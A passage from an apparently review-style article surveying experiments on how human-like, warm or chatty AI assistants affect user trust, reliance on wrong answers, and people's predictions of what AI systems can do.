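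Participants who saw the adviser as more human-like thought its advice was slightly riskier overall, although the paper's headline finding is that human-likeness indirectly reduces perceived risk. They rated how risky it would be to follow the adviser's recommendation, again on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each extra point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, a reduction of 0.07 points in perceived risk for each point of human-likeness. However, among people with the same cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.154 points *more* perceived risk. Together, these give an increase of about 0.08 points for each point of human-likeness.

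A human-like adviser was associated with slightly lower perceived risk among people who said they knew little about finance, and slightly higher perceived risk among those who said they knew a lot. Among those who said they knew little, the reduction through cognitive trust (0.093) was larger than the direct increase (0.042, which was too small to distinguish from zero). Among those who said they knew a lot, the direct increase (0.161) was larger than the reduction (0.060). These comparisons leave out a smaller path through affective trust.

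The researchers did not compare sound recommendations with reckless ones, so the results don't show whether the novices were fooled or the knowledgeable group was too suspicious. They also measured financial knowledge by asking people how much they had, and some confident people know little about finance.

Kadambi and colleagues tested the effects of a chatbot's apparent warmth and competence separately. Their 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, had more than 2,000 interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination. For the other 57, they varied affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's state of mind) in the same way. The table shows the changes in average ratings on seven-point scales.

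| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth had the largest effect on human-likeness, and competence had the largest effect on trust. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people took ChatGPT's advice more readily if they credited it with knowledge, but not if they credited it with feelings. Warmth raised trust about a quarter as much as competence did. Almost all of that increase came from raising warmth from minimal to medium. Raising it from medium to maximal made no significant difference, so people may mainly have been reacting against coldness.

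Some of the trust that came with competence may have been well founded, because a model instructed to show minimal competence may give worse answers. The researchers asked only about impressions, so their results show what raises reported trust but not whether people trusted the right answers.

Human-likeness may also change how people respond to other evidence about a system. Penn State describes a study in which 135 adults consulted an AI playing a doctor, and a second AI agreed or disagreed with it. Agreement had a positive effect and disagreement a negative one, but only among people who saw the doctor as more human-like. This is another correlation with perceived human-likeness, so it does not show that making the doctor more human-like would have the same result. If it would, an experiment that measures only average trust could miss the effect, because increases after agreement and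 decreases after disagreement would partly cancel out.

### Trust in false information

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how an AI assistant's conversational style affects people's trust in false information. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a set of samples and received an answer containing misinformation. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). According to Digital Trends, one version of the assistant used small talk, remembered details and typed out its replies gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. People who used the chatty version found the information more credible.

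The extra trust was clearly misplaced here, because the ginger claim deserved almost none. We cannot tell whether the extra trust in the talking car or the financial adviser was misplaced without knowing how much trust each deserved. Liao and Sundar still measured only reported trust, since participants rated the information and did not have to act on it.

The experiment also cannot show whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose a plain assistant convinces 40 percent of users of any claim, true or false, and a chatty one convinces 50 percent. Chattiness would look harmful in an experiment with only false claims and helpful in one with only true claims. Users would be equally bad at telling the claims apart with either assistant, and whether chattiness did more good than harm would depend on how often the assistant was right.

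Liao and Sundar explain their result by a change in people's assumptions about machines. The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut, the assumption that machines give more objective information than people because machines are free of human bias. The *negative* machine heuristic is the assumption that machines are mechanistic and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. They found that a conversational style made people less likely to apply the negative heuristic, which made them less sceptical of what the assistant told them.

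This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. In an earlier conference abstract on an experiment with the same design and number of people, Liao and Sundar linked the higher trust to the "social presence heuristic", a mental shortcut that comes from feeling that one is dealing with another person. Both explanations may be right, since a machine that feels like company probably also seems less mechanical. Whether a machine can detect emotions has little to do with whether ginger cures cancer, so if the newer explanation is correct, the people who doubted the plain assistant were right partly by accident and might have doubted a correct answer for the same reason.

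People who hold the positive version of the heuristic, and trust a machine because it seems objective, may trust it less when it acts like a person, for example by making small talk. This may be especially true on subjects where they value detachment. Reani and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that an informal style may make a financial adviser seem less professional.

Liao and Sundar also tested whether checking the information would help. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Some could click a button to see evidence about the claim, some had to click it before continuing, and others had no way to check. McVerry reports that the icon alone was not enough, and that trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. These people may have been more sceptical to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of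 optional checking. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to use it.

### Warmth and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came closer to everyday use by mixing right and wrong answers. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot. For each person, the chatbot answered three randomly chosen questions correctly and the other three incorrectly. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but some participants saw the chatbot choose the *Anopheles* mosquito.

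Participants could also look up answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Earlier studies had often relied on people to report whether they had checked. Yazan and colleagues compared how often participants agreed with the chatbot when it was right and when it was wrong. They found both over-reliance and under-reliance, even though participants could easily check the answers. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm.

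People chose wrong answers, which is better evidence of harm than a rise in reported trust. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the warm style made people more uncertain. The questions were also so obscure that participants had little knowledge to weigh against the chatbot's answer. Few would have known, for example, which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. Warmth might have less effect on a doctor who asks about a familiar drug.

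Whether people checked an answer depended more on their own attitudes than on the answer. Some checked everything because they wrongly assumed that the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others trusted it by default and never checked. Neither group picked out the answers that most needed checking, and their trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity, because it applied to chatbots in general. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, and so did people who consulted another AI system. Searching the web did not predict higher accuracy. However, people chose whether and where to check, so these comparisons do not show that consulting another AI system helped.

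Yazan and colleagues also cite other work with similar findings. Takayanagi and colleagues found that people put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser even though its guidance was objectively worse. Anderl and colleagues found that people considered information more credible in a conversation than in static text, and were worse at spotting inaccuracies in the conversation. Xiao and colleagues, however, found that a warm chatbot made people perceive less risk but did not make them more willing to accept it.

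In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the warm and neutral chatbots were equally accurate. Outside the laboratory they might not be, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate. The two effects would compound. As an invented example, suppose a neutral assistant gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong and its users accept half of those, or 10. If a warm version gets 27 wrong and its users accept 60 percent of those, they accept about 16. A study that measured only the model's accuracy or only people's behaviour would miss part of this increase.

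### Countries and generations

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, the same chatbot seemed more human in some countries than in others. On a five-point scale, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated its human-likeness at 3.98 on average, compared with 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. These differences could reflect culture, how well GPT-4o wrote in each language, or how readily people in each country choose high numbers on a questionnaire.

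Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also conclude that human-like design can raise trust in one country and reduce it in another. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the human-like chatbots and were more likely to see them as friends. In Japan, people reported less trust when the chatbot had a name, an emoji and an informal style without the extra warmth. The researchers suggest that familiarity with human-like machines may have made Japanese users more sensitive to inauthentic ones. They also note that some researchers would have expected the opposite, because Japanese religious traditions attribute spirit to objects.

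The evidence for these country differences is weak, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. Only about 100 people in each country used each version of the chatbot. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, testing three human-like versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Even if human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would probably look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. The differences they highlight were in reported trust, not in the trust game. Still, a result from American users may not apply elsewhere, and a larger study in Brazil and Japan could test these two patterns.

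Young adults seem less inclined to see chatbots as human-like. Cohn and colleagues compared four American generations and found that the youngest, Gen Z (aged 18 to 26), rated the simulated model as less human-like, less competent and less trustworthy, and its answers as less accurate. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings of human-likeness rose with age to an estimated peak at around 48 and then fell, though the exact age is uncertain because of rounding.

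Cohn and colleagues found no interaction between generation and the human-like cues, so speech raised perceived accuracy in much the same way for all four generations, despite Gen Z's lower trust. Lower trust doesn't by itself show better calibration. Baby Boomers (aged 58 to 78) were more likely to check information about medication and health disorders, and Gen Z was more likely to check information about cooking. People may check more carefully where they have more at stake or more experience. Because the study took place at a single point in time, it can't show whether Gen Z will become more trusting with age.

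### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they used different cues and measured different things.

| Study | Human-like cue | Measure | Effect of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn and colleagues | Speech as well as text | Reported trust and perceived accuracy | Answers seemed more accurate |
| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and friendly style | Reported trust | No significant change |
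| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Name, informal design and warm conversation | Reported trust and points in a trust game | No significant change overall |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth | Reported trust | Higher by 0.60 points out of 7 |
| Liao and Sundar | Chatty style | Reported trust in false information | Higher |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm style | Reliance compared with accuracy | More agreement with wrong answers |

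The effects appear more consistently when researchers ask about a particular answer than about the system as a whole. Speech made answers seem more accurate, a chatty style made a false health claim more credible, and warmth made people agree with wrong answers to trivia questions. By contrast, Reani and colleagues asked about the adviser's general competence and goodwill, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked about trust in AI and had people entrust points to the chatbot. A friendly tone may make people more willing to accept an answer as they read it without changing their considered opinion of the system. If so, users could accept more mistakes after a company introduces a new persona, even if a survey finds that their trust has not risen.

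Kadambi and colleagues found a clear effect of warmth on trust in the chatbot, which does not fit this pattern. But each of the 58 people in that part of their experiment tried every level of warmth, so the differences would have been obvious. In the other two experiments that asked about the whole system, each person saw only one version. Real users are somewhere in between, because they may use one assistant for months and then notice a sudden change in its manner after an update.

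The task probably matters too. A conversation about favourite foods contains few claims that could be wrong, so people have little reason to decide how far to trust the chatbot. In health and trivia, they have to judge facts they may not know. In finance, they may read friendliness as a sales tactic as well as goodwill. People can also react in opposite ways to the same kind of task. Reani and colleagues cite an older experiment in which Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines. The eyes made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to those who felt powerful.

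The content of an answer may matter more than who seems to be giving it. PsyPost reports on an experiment in which people discussed their own unsupported beliefs with an AI system. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an "expert", which many took to mean a person. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 percentage points on average, and belief in other unsupported ideas by about 6, whichever description people heard. The system made the same kinds of arguments to everyone, tailored to each person's belief. Unlike a bare answer to a trivia question, these arguments gave people something to assess besides the source.

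A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, could give a more precise average effect. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of robot studies that found human-likeness reliably increased trust. But robots have bodies, and people often share a room with them, so the result may not apply to chatbots. An average would also be hard to interpret if it combined trust in correct answers, trust in false ones and points in a game. Of the six experiments in the table, only the one by Yazan and colleagues compared reliance on right answers with reliance on wrong ones. None of the six appears to have tested whether people could predict which questions a system would get right.

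## Experiments and surveys on what people think AI can do

To predict which questions an assistant will get right, people usually have to generalise from the few answers they have seen. They do the same with each other. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people*, someone whose friend is always correcting people's grammar might assume the friend is also good at constructing sentences. Such guesses about people are often right, because related skills tend to go together.

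### From one answer to the next

When people see an AI model answer a question, they tend to use the answer to judge whether the model will get other questions right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) formalizes this as the human generalization function. The function takes the first question, the model's answer and a second question, and gives the probability the person assigns to the model answering the second question correctly.

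In an online survey, participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named the model. The questions came from 79 sets of test tasks, which covered school subjects, law and business, as well as puzzles that researchers had chosen because they were difficult for language models. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

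In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually left their estimate unchanged. Few would think differently about a model's arithmetic, for example, after seeing it answer a question about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on.

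BERT could also predict which new pairs would change people's estimates, scoring 0.81 on the 0.5-to-1 scale that Barkan and colleagues used for models' estimates of their own success. A simpler method that used only whether the model's first answer was right scored 0.60. So people generalise in fairly regular ways, and they seem to react more to mistakes. On average, BERT predicted a 46 percent chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one.

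These regular habits can still mislead people. In one pair of questions, people became more confident that a model could solve ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)), a basic arithmetic problem whose answer is −3, after seeing it correctly answer an economics question about how rising income affects saving and spending. Llama-2 70B, then one of the larger open models, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also solved one football puzzle about which players had swapped positions but failed another with almost the same wording.

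### Why a better model can be harder to judge

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can serve its users worse. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who tests the first model may correctly conclude that it is good only for arithmetic, while someone who tests the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If each user then asks 100 questions of every kind they think their model can handle, the first user gets 100 right answers out of 100, and the second gets 200 out of 300.

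To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of what people would expect from eight models with the models' answers. They gave each model a score between 0 and 1, and varied how heavily the score penalised misplaced confidence. The lightest penalty suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong, and the heaviest suits a user who must be 99 percent sure the model is right.

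GPT-4, the most capable model, had the highest score of the eight models with the lightest penalty for mistakes (0.569) and the lowest with the heaviest (0.379). Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, had the highest score with the heaviest penalty (0.392). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

That conclusion rests on small differences. With the heaviest penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that are wrong. The scores imply that people would have given any of the eight models a little over a 60 percent chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and GPT-4 only a percentage point or two more than Alpaca. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance may also have affected the models' ranking.

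The overconfidence is much clearer. A person who gave every question a 50 percent chance would score 0.5 under any penalty. People's predicted expectations scored worse than 0.5 for all eight models whenever the user needed to be at least 90 percent sure. GPT-4's greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee.

All of these models are old, and newer ones answer far more of the questions correctly. But people who see a long run of right answers have fewer chances to learn which questions the models get wrong. The survey covered only what people conclude from a single answer, and Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they get to know the technology.

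### Judging AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose that many of these guesses follow a rule they call human projection. People assume that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for AI. They also think of ability within a subject as a single quantity, so they take solving a hard problem as strong evidence of high ability and failing an easy one as strong evidence of low ability. Examiners make similar assumptions when they score standardised tests.

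An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to perform like a strong or a weak mathematics student. The user expects a strong student to solve 98 percent of easy problems and 80 percent of hard ones, and a weak student to solve 60 percent of easy problems and 10 percent of hard ones. The user then sees the assistant solve one hard problem. The probability that it is strong rises from 50 percent to about 89 percent (0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10)). The user now expects it to solve about 94 percent of easy problems (0.89 × 98 + 0.11 × 60).

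Suppose the assistant actually solves 66 percent of both kinds of problem, a rate Dreyfuss and Raux used in one of their experiments. The table also shows what the user would have expected after seeing the assistant fail one easy problem instead.

| What the user has seen | Expected success on easy problems | Expected success on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 79% | 45% |
| One hard problem solved | 94% | 72% |
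| One easy problem failed | 62% | 13% |
| *Actual success rate* | *66%* | *66%* |

After the assistant succeeds on a hard problem, the user may stop checking its answers to easy ones, a third of which are wrong. After it fails on an easy problem, the user may never try it on hard ones, where it could be most useful. The calculation is correct in both cases, and the error comes entirely from imagining the assistant as a student.

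In their first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people think this way. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the adults. But it got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

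The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers. On average, people overestimated ChatGPT on the easiest problems, giving it about a 90 percent chance of answering correctly, and underestimated it on the hardest, giving it about 65 percent. It actually got about 80 percent right at every level of difficulty. Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell more steeply with difficulty, from about 85 to 30 percent.

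The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or that they thought of it as a person who is very good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second explanation. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the randomly chosen person, the slope for that person was almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

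Participants also revised their expectations as the theory predicts. They became more optimistic about ChatGPT's chances on another problem after seeing it solve a hard problem than after seeing it solve an easy one. The researchers estimated that if 80 percentage points more people got one problem wrong than another, a success on the harder problem would raise the forecast by about 13 points more. Failures on easy problems also lowered expectations more than failures on hard ones, but this effect was less than half as strong.

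### The same system with a name and as a black box

Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment is directly relevant to whether a character helps people understand what a system can do. They reasoned that the more human-like an AI is, the more people would project onto it, judging how hard a task is for the AI by how hard it is for people. In their model, the difficulty people perceive is λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for AI), where λ ranges from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). They assumed that human-like cues raise λ.

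Complete projection leads to all-or-nothing decisions. A firm that uses AI only for hard tasks may see it do better than its staff. If the firm thinks of ability as a single quantity, it will conclude that the AI is more able overall and hand over the easy tasks as well, even if the staff do those better. A firm that avoids AI altogether never sees evidence that could change its mind.

In the experiment, participants chose between a person and an AI system for each of 60 mathematics problems, and learned after each choice whether their chosen solver had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. For one group, the AI was named "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. For the other group, the researchers called the AI a "black box" and avoided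 any human reference. At the end, all participants chose who should do 10 more problems of each kind.

The table shows these final choices and how many of the 20 problems each would solve on average.

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 | Chosen by the "Morgan" group | Chosen by the "black box" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
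| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| People for everything, or AI for easy problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

Unlike Chen and colleagues' videos, the two descriptions introduced a system whose success rates the researchers knew, so participants' choices could show whether they had learned those rates. More people chose well in the black box group than in the Morgan group. The Morgan group was also more likely to expect similar results on both kinds of problem, while in the black box group, beliefs about one kind ended up unrelated to beliefs about the other. In Lee and See's terms, the Morgan group's judgments lacked specificity, because they judged the assistant as a whole even after seeing dozens of results.

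The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and the difference in the share who chose best was barely statistically significant. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who used AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" level for the second sample. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the first result.

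Besides removing a name, the black box condition used a label that is close to a warning not to assume anything, and the group began with lower expectations of the AI. After the researchers adjusted for those expectations, the groups still differed in how many people used the AI for everything. Even so, a neutral label such as "the program" might have a smaller effect.

The researchers also chose problems on which the AI's results were very unlike a person's. If the AI had done worse on problems that people find harder, assuming that Morgan was like a person would have been a useful shortcut. So whether a character helps or hinders understanding depends partly on how closely the system's strengths and weaknesses resemble people's, which varies between models and subject areas.

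Projection can also make people reject a good system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what a person might have said. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on brands of baby food, but only the baby food advice seems absurd.

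Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49 percent then chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 percent of those who saw the stranger mistakes. Only 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second went on to use it. Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the parents who lost faith in it had taken a strange mistake as a sign of general incompetence, which it might have been in a human adviser.

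### Newer tests of the same idea

In a related experiment, people did not react as strongly to mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents each time it succeeded.

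People who had seen more failures bid less, as expected. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. The researchers had predicted a clear gap, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A questionnaire did suggest that mistakes on easy diagrams made people less optimistic about AI's performance in general.

This result contradicts Dreyfuss and Raux less than it first appears to. In their mathematics experiment, too, difficulty mattered less after failures than after successes, and Anthis and colleagues varied only where the failures fell. Anthis and colleagues also compared average bids. Someone who had learned that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complex ones might bid less for the first and more for the second, with the same average as someone who had learned nothing. The experiment therefore shows that people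 did not avoid a tool with uneven ability, but it doesn't show whether they understood where the tool would fail.

The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. If participants had taken its success rate in the demonstration as their own chance of success, the best bid would have been 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five. The actual averages were 27 and 21 cents, so a large difference in capability produced only a small difference in reliance. (They may also have doubted their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the tool themselves.)

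Anthis and colleagues argue that a system does not need to be human-like to be predictable. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people know what to expect of them. The paper distinguishes how well a system's abilities match people's prior expectations from how clearly people can see those abilities. Human-likeness could help a system match expectations, but experience or an obvious pattern of errors could make up for its absence. On this view, a plain description of an assistant's weaknesses might make it as predictable as a character would.

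The pattern is rarely so obvious in chat assistants, because one program under one name does many unrelated jobs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants carried their expectations from one task into the next when they should have started afresh. The paper's interpretation is that people picture a single agent and apply that picture to everything the system does. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), which tested earlier systems, found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also tended to overestimate the agents' performance relative to their own.

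Two further studies suggest that people overestimate the help they get from AI. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study, compared the share of ChatGPT users who believed they had solved a problem correctly with the share of solutions that were correct. The first share was higher by 9.5 percentage points on the first problem, 12.8 on the second and 21.5 on the third. However, it covers only people who had consulted ChatGPT, while the share of correct solutions covers everyone who tried the problem. If ChatGPT users did better than the rest, the gap among them was smaller than these figures.

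*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. The study used an easy and a difficult version of each of 12 kinds of task, such as writing a short thank-you note. People might well make this mistake if they think AI is most dependable on easy work. But AI may also bring little benefit on a simple task just because the task takes so little time without it.

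### Reading confidence into an answer

People also judge how sure a system seems to be. This is useful with a colleague, because a person who hesitates is often less likely to be right. Colombatto and Fleming found that people attributed more confidence to AI than to humans even when both behaved identically. They found this for general knowledge questions and judgements about images, and under several descriptions of the agents. The effect was weaker for categorising emotions, which people tend to regard as more subjective.

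Since the behaviour was the same, the observers must have read the extra confidence into it. In a further experiment, Colombatto and Fleming traced this to people's existing beliefs about the agents' capabilities. So someone who expects a machine to be good at a task will tend to see its answers as confident, and may take that apparent confidence as more evidence of its ability.

The speed of a reply can also affect how people judge it. Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov at New York University had 240 people rate chatbot answers that arrived after different delays. Washington Square News (2026) reports that people consistently rated slower answers as more useful and intelligent, although the output was the same. According to NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, people may take a pause to mean the AI is "thinking", as they would in a conversation.

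The researchers in this experiment set the delay themselves, so it contained no information about the quality of the answer, but in everyday use it might. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Devic, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found that the length of this reasoning is a useful indication of how confident one should be in the answer. If models write more on harder questions, a long wait is a reason to check the answer more carefully. Users who take the wait as a sign of careful thought would then trust the system most when its answers are least certain. This still needs to be tested, because delays also depend on other factors, such as how busy the company's servers are.

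### Minds, intelligence and advice

Researchers have used surveys to ask more directly what sort of mind people think AI has. In 2024, Colombatto and Fleming reported that 67 percent of their sample attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. This does not show that the same people overestimated its ability, since someone might think that ChatGPT has faint experiences and still expect it to get dates wrong.

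In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) asked 529 people to rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT, humans, animals and robots. For thinking, they placed ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots but below adults. But for experience, such as the ability to feel, they placed it below everything except robots. Stone also varied whether a news story described AI in human or computational terms, but this made no difference to the ratings.

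By contrast, Chen and colleagues' companion video did change people's ratings, perhaps because a whole video is more persuasive than the wording of a news story. Their result gives critics of words like "learned" and "lied" in the press more reason to worry than Stone's does, but neither study tested whether people's beliefs about what AI can do became less accurate.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence tended to take its advice more, but people who credited it with more feelings did not.

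This is a correlation, and other things could explain it. Good results from ChatGPT in the past may have raised both some participants' opinion of its intelligence and their willingness to listen to it. Others may just like new technology. The correlation also doesn't show whether people followed only the good advice.

### When people notice a capability

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people trust a system more when they notice that it can do more things. They ran the study in July 2026 with 270 American users of Reddit, a discussion site. Participants saw a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. For some, the assistant only summarised the post, while for others it also labelled the topic and checked the facts. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

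People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more, but they did not reliably rate it as more intelligent or human-like, and they did not trust it more. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of these ratings. In this setting, people noticed a broader range of functions without concluding that the assistant did each of them better. This was sensible, since an assistant can have a fact-checking function that makes mistakes.

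The researchers measured three kinds of trust separately: ability (whether the assistant seems competent), integrity (whether it seems honest), and benevolence (whether it seems to have the user's interests at heart). People who thought the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on all three, most of all on ability. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like rated it higher only on benevolence, and the link between human-likeness and perceived ability was close to zero.

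This result matches the distinction that Everett and colleagues draw between performance trust and moral trust, and suggests that an assistant that seems like a person may also seem kinder, but not necessarily more competent. However, participants answered all of these questions in one sitting after seeing the assistant, so feeling that it was on their side may have made it seem more like a person, rather than the reverse. The assistant also had few human-like features, and its average rating for human-likeness was only 2.61 out of 7, so the result may not apply to a talkative assistant with a name.

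Mao and colleagues could not check whether participants' opinions of the assistant's ability were correct. They had prepared its output in advance and reviewed it for accuracy, so the panel was not connected to a working system. Participants rated the assistant's ability at an average of 5.40 out of 7 after a single encounter, but there was no record of its successes and failures to compare with that rating.

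### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI, so that people weren't limited to the traits listed in a questionnaire. They collected more than 12,000 metaphors over a year, grouped them into types ranging from tools to thieves, and measured how human-like, warm and competent each made AI seem. Both the metaphors and these impressions predicted people's trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it.

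A person who calls AI a thief probably distrusted it before choosing the metaphor. The metaphor may also not be about capability, since someone can call AI a thief and still think it is capable. Because the question was about AI in general and not a particular system or task, people's trust can't be compared with an accuracy figure to tell whether it was too high or too low. A survey like this can show which metaphors for AI are common and which are associated with trust, but not which ones help people predict what a system will get right.

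### The people who build and use it at work

*How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups held in October and November 2023 with 30 American tech workers, including engineers, designers, product managers, policy analysts and writers. The researchers, who work at Google, gave examples of technologies that people sometimes call human-like but offered no definition, so that participants would use their own.

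The workers had different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what "human-like" meant. They had little guidance from their employers or from research, so they relied on what each had picked up in their own job. They still named a wide range of possible harms to individuals, their professions and society. Díaz and colleagues conclude that developers should specify which human-like quality they want a product to have and why, because different qualities carry different risks. A team that simply aims for a "human-like" assistant may add a chatty tone, an emotional style and the appearance of reasoning without considering what each will lead users to expect.

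Díaz and colleagues describe human-likeness as a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, and accept that it can also be useful. Focus groups are good for finding hazards that researchers have overlooked, but they can't show how often a hazard causes harm. These took place when chatbots were still new to most workplaces, and only four of the 30 participants had worked on training models. Most of the others, like other users, had to work out what the systems could do from the answers they happened to see.

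## Experiments on correcting misplaced trust

Most users have to guess an assistant's weak points from the answers they happen to see. Its developer could help by having it express doubt about particular answers, introducing it more modestly, describing it in plainer language or reminding people that it is an AI. Any of these might lead people to accept fewer wrong answers. However, a remedy corrects misplaced trust only if it makes people more selective, because people who doubt everything also reject more right answers.

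### Expressions of doubt

People often judge a colleague's answer by how hesitant it sounds. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether hesitation in an AI system's answers makes people more careful. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Three groups saw answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine called "AI System A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, choosing four questions it had answered correctly and four it had got wrong.

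One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For two other groups, the researchers added hedges to some answers at random, using the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers. All four groups could search the web.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | "It's not clear, but..." | "I'm not sure, but..." |
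|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answers that were correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| How human-like the AI seemed (1 to 5) | – | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

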